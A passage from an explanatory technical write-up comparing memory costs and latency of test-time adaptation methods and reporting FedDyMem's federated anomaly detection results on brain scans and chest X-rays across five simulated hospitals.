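| Gaussian mixture, 9 known classes (VisDA) | 0.15 MB |
| Gaussian mixture, 200 known classes (DomainNet) | 3.3 MB |

The mixture is small because it uses only 64 features, reduced from 2,048, so each class takes up about 17 kB. The layer that reduces them takes up about 0.5 MB. Without the reduction, the covariance matrices for 200 classes would take up 3.4 GB. Schlachter and colleagues report that the reduction also improved accuracy.

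These figures leave out the working memory needed to update the network, and that memory can be larger than the mixture. To calculate an update, the device has to hold intermediate results from many layers for a whole batch. DART doesn't need this memory because it leaves the network unchanged.

Waiting for a batch to fill can take longer than the calculation. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second fills a batch of 64 in about two seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels almost 60 metres. A clinic that takes ten X-rays an hour would need more than six hours to fill the same batch. Searching the full ImageNet record added only about 3 milliseconds per picture in Sun and colleagues' tests. A system can avoid the wait by answering with its current model and learning once the batch is full, but it has to store the inputs until then.

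### Brain scans and chest X-rays in five simulated hospitals

Chen and colleagues also tested FedDyMem on medical images. They divided public datasets unevenly among five simulated hospitals, so the privacy limits came from the experiment's design rather than a real hospital's policy. The brain task used MRI and CT scans from three datasets, and the X-ray task used three datasets from different institutions.

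Each hospital trained only on normal images and kept both those images and its trained layers. It sent the server averaged features, about 22 MB per round at 4 bytes per number, compared with 43 MB for the weights FedAvg would send. The detector had to distinguish normal images from abnormal ones, which is a narrower task than recognising any unfamiliar input because all the test images were brain scans or chest X-rays.

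| Training | What leaves the hospital | Brain AUROC | X-ray AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital alone | nothing | 0.507 | 0.610 |
| Same detector with FedAvg | network weights | 0.502 | 0.615 |
| FedDyMem | averaged features | 0.893 | 0.803 |
| Same detector, pooled images | all images | 0.904 | 0.811 |
| Best detector tested, pooled images | all images | 0.987 | 0.849 |

FedDyMem scored only about one AUROC point lower than the same detector trained on pooled images. The best pooled detectors, InpFormer for brain scans and UniAD for X-rays, did considerably better, and AUROC understates the difference. If the scores of normal and abnormal images followed Gaussian distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of normal images would catch about 54% of abnormal brain scans with FedDyMem and 94% with InpFormer. For X-rays, the figures would be 33% with FedDyMem and 43% with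 UniAD, so even the best pooled detector would miss more than half of the abnormal images.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of detector. InpFormer reached 0.889 on brain scans with FedAvg, almost the same as FedDyMem, so FedAvg's failure in the second row is partly specific to the detector used there. The detector may also partly explain the results of the hospitals working alone. Their near-chance result on brain scans may also reflect the mixture of scan types, since a hospital that trained mostly on MRI could flag normal CT scans as abnormal. A hospital that screened only scans like its own might do better.

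The shared memory also helped a hospital that joined after training. Using only its own normal images, the hospital reached an AUROC of 0.507 on brain scans and 0.610 on X-rays. After adapting with the shared memory, it reached 0.878 and 0.797 without receiving any other hospital's images.
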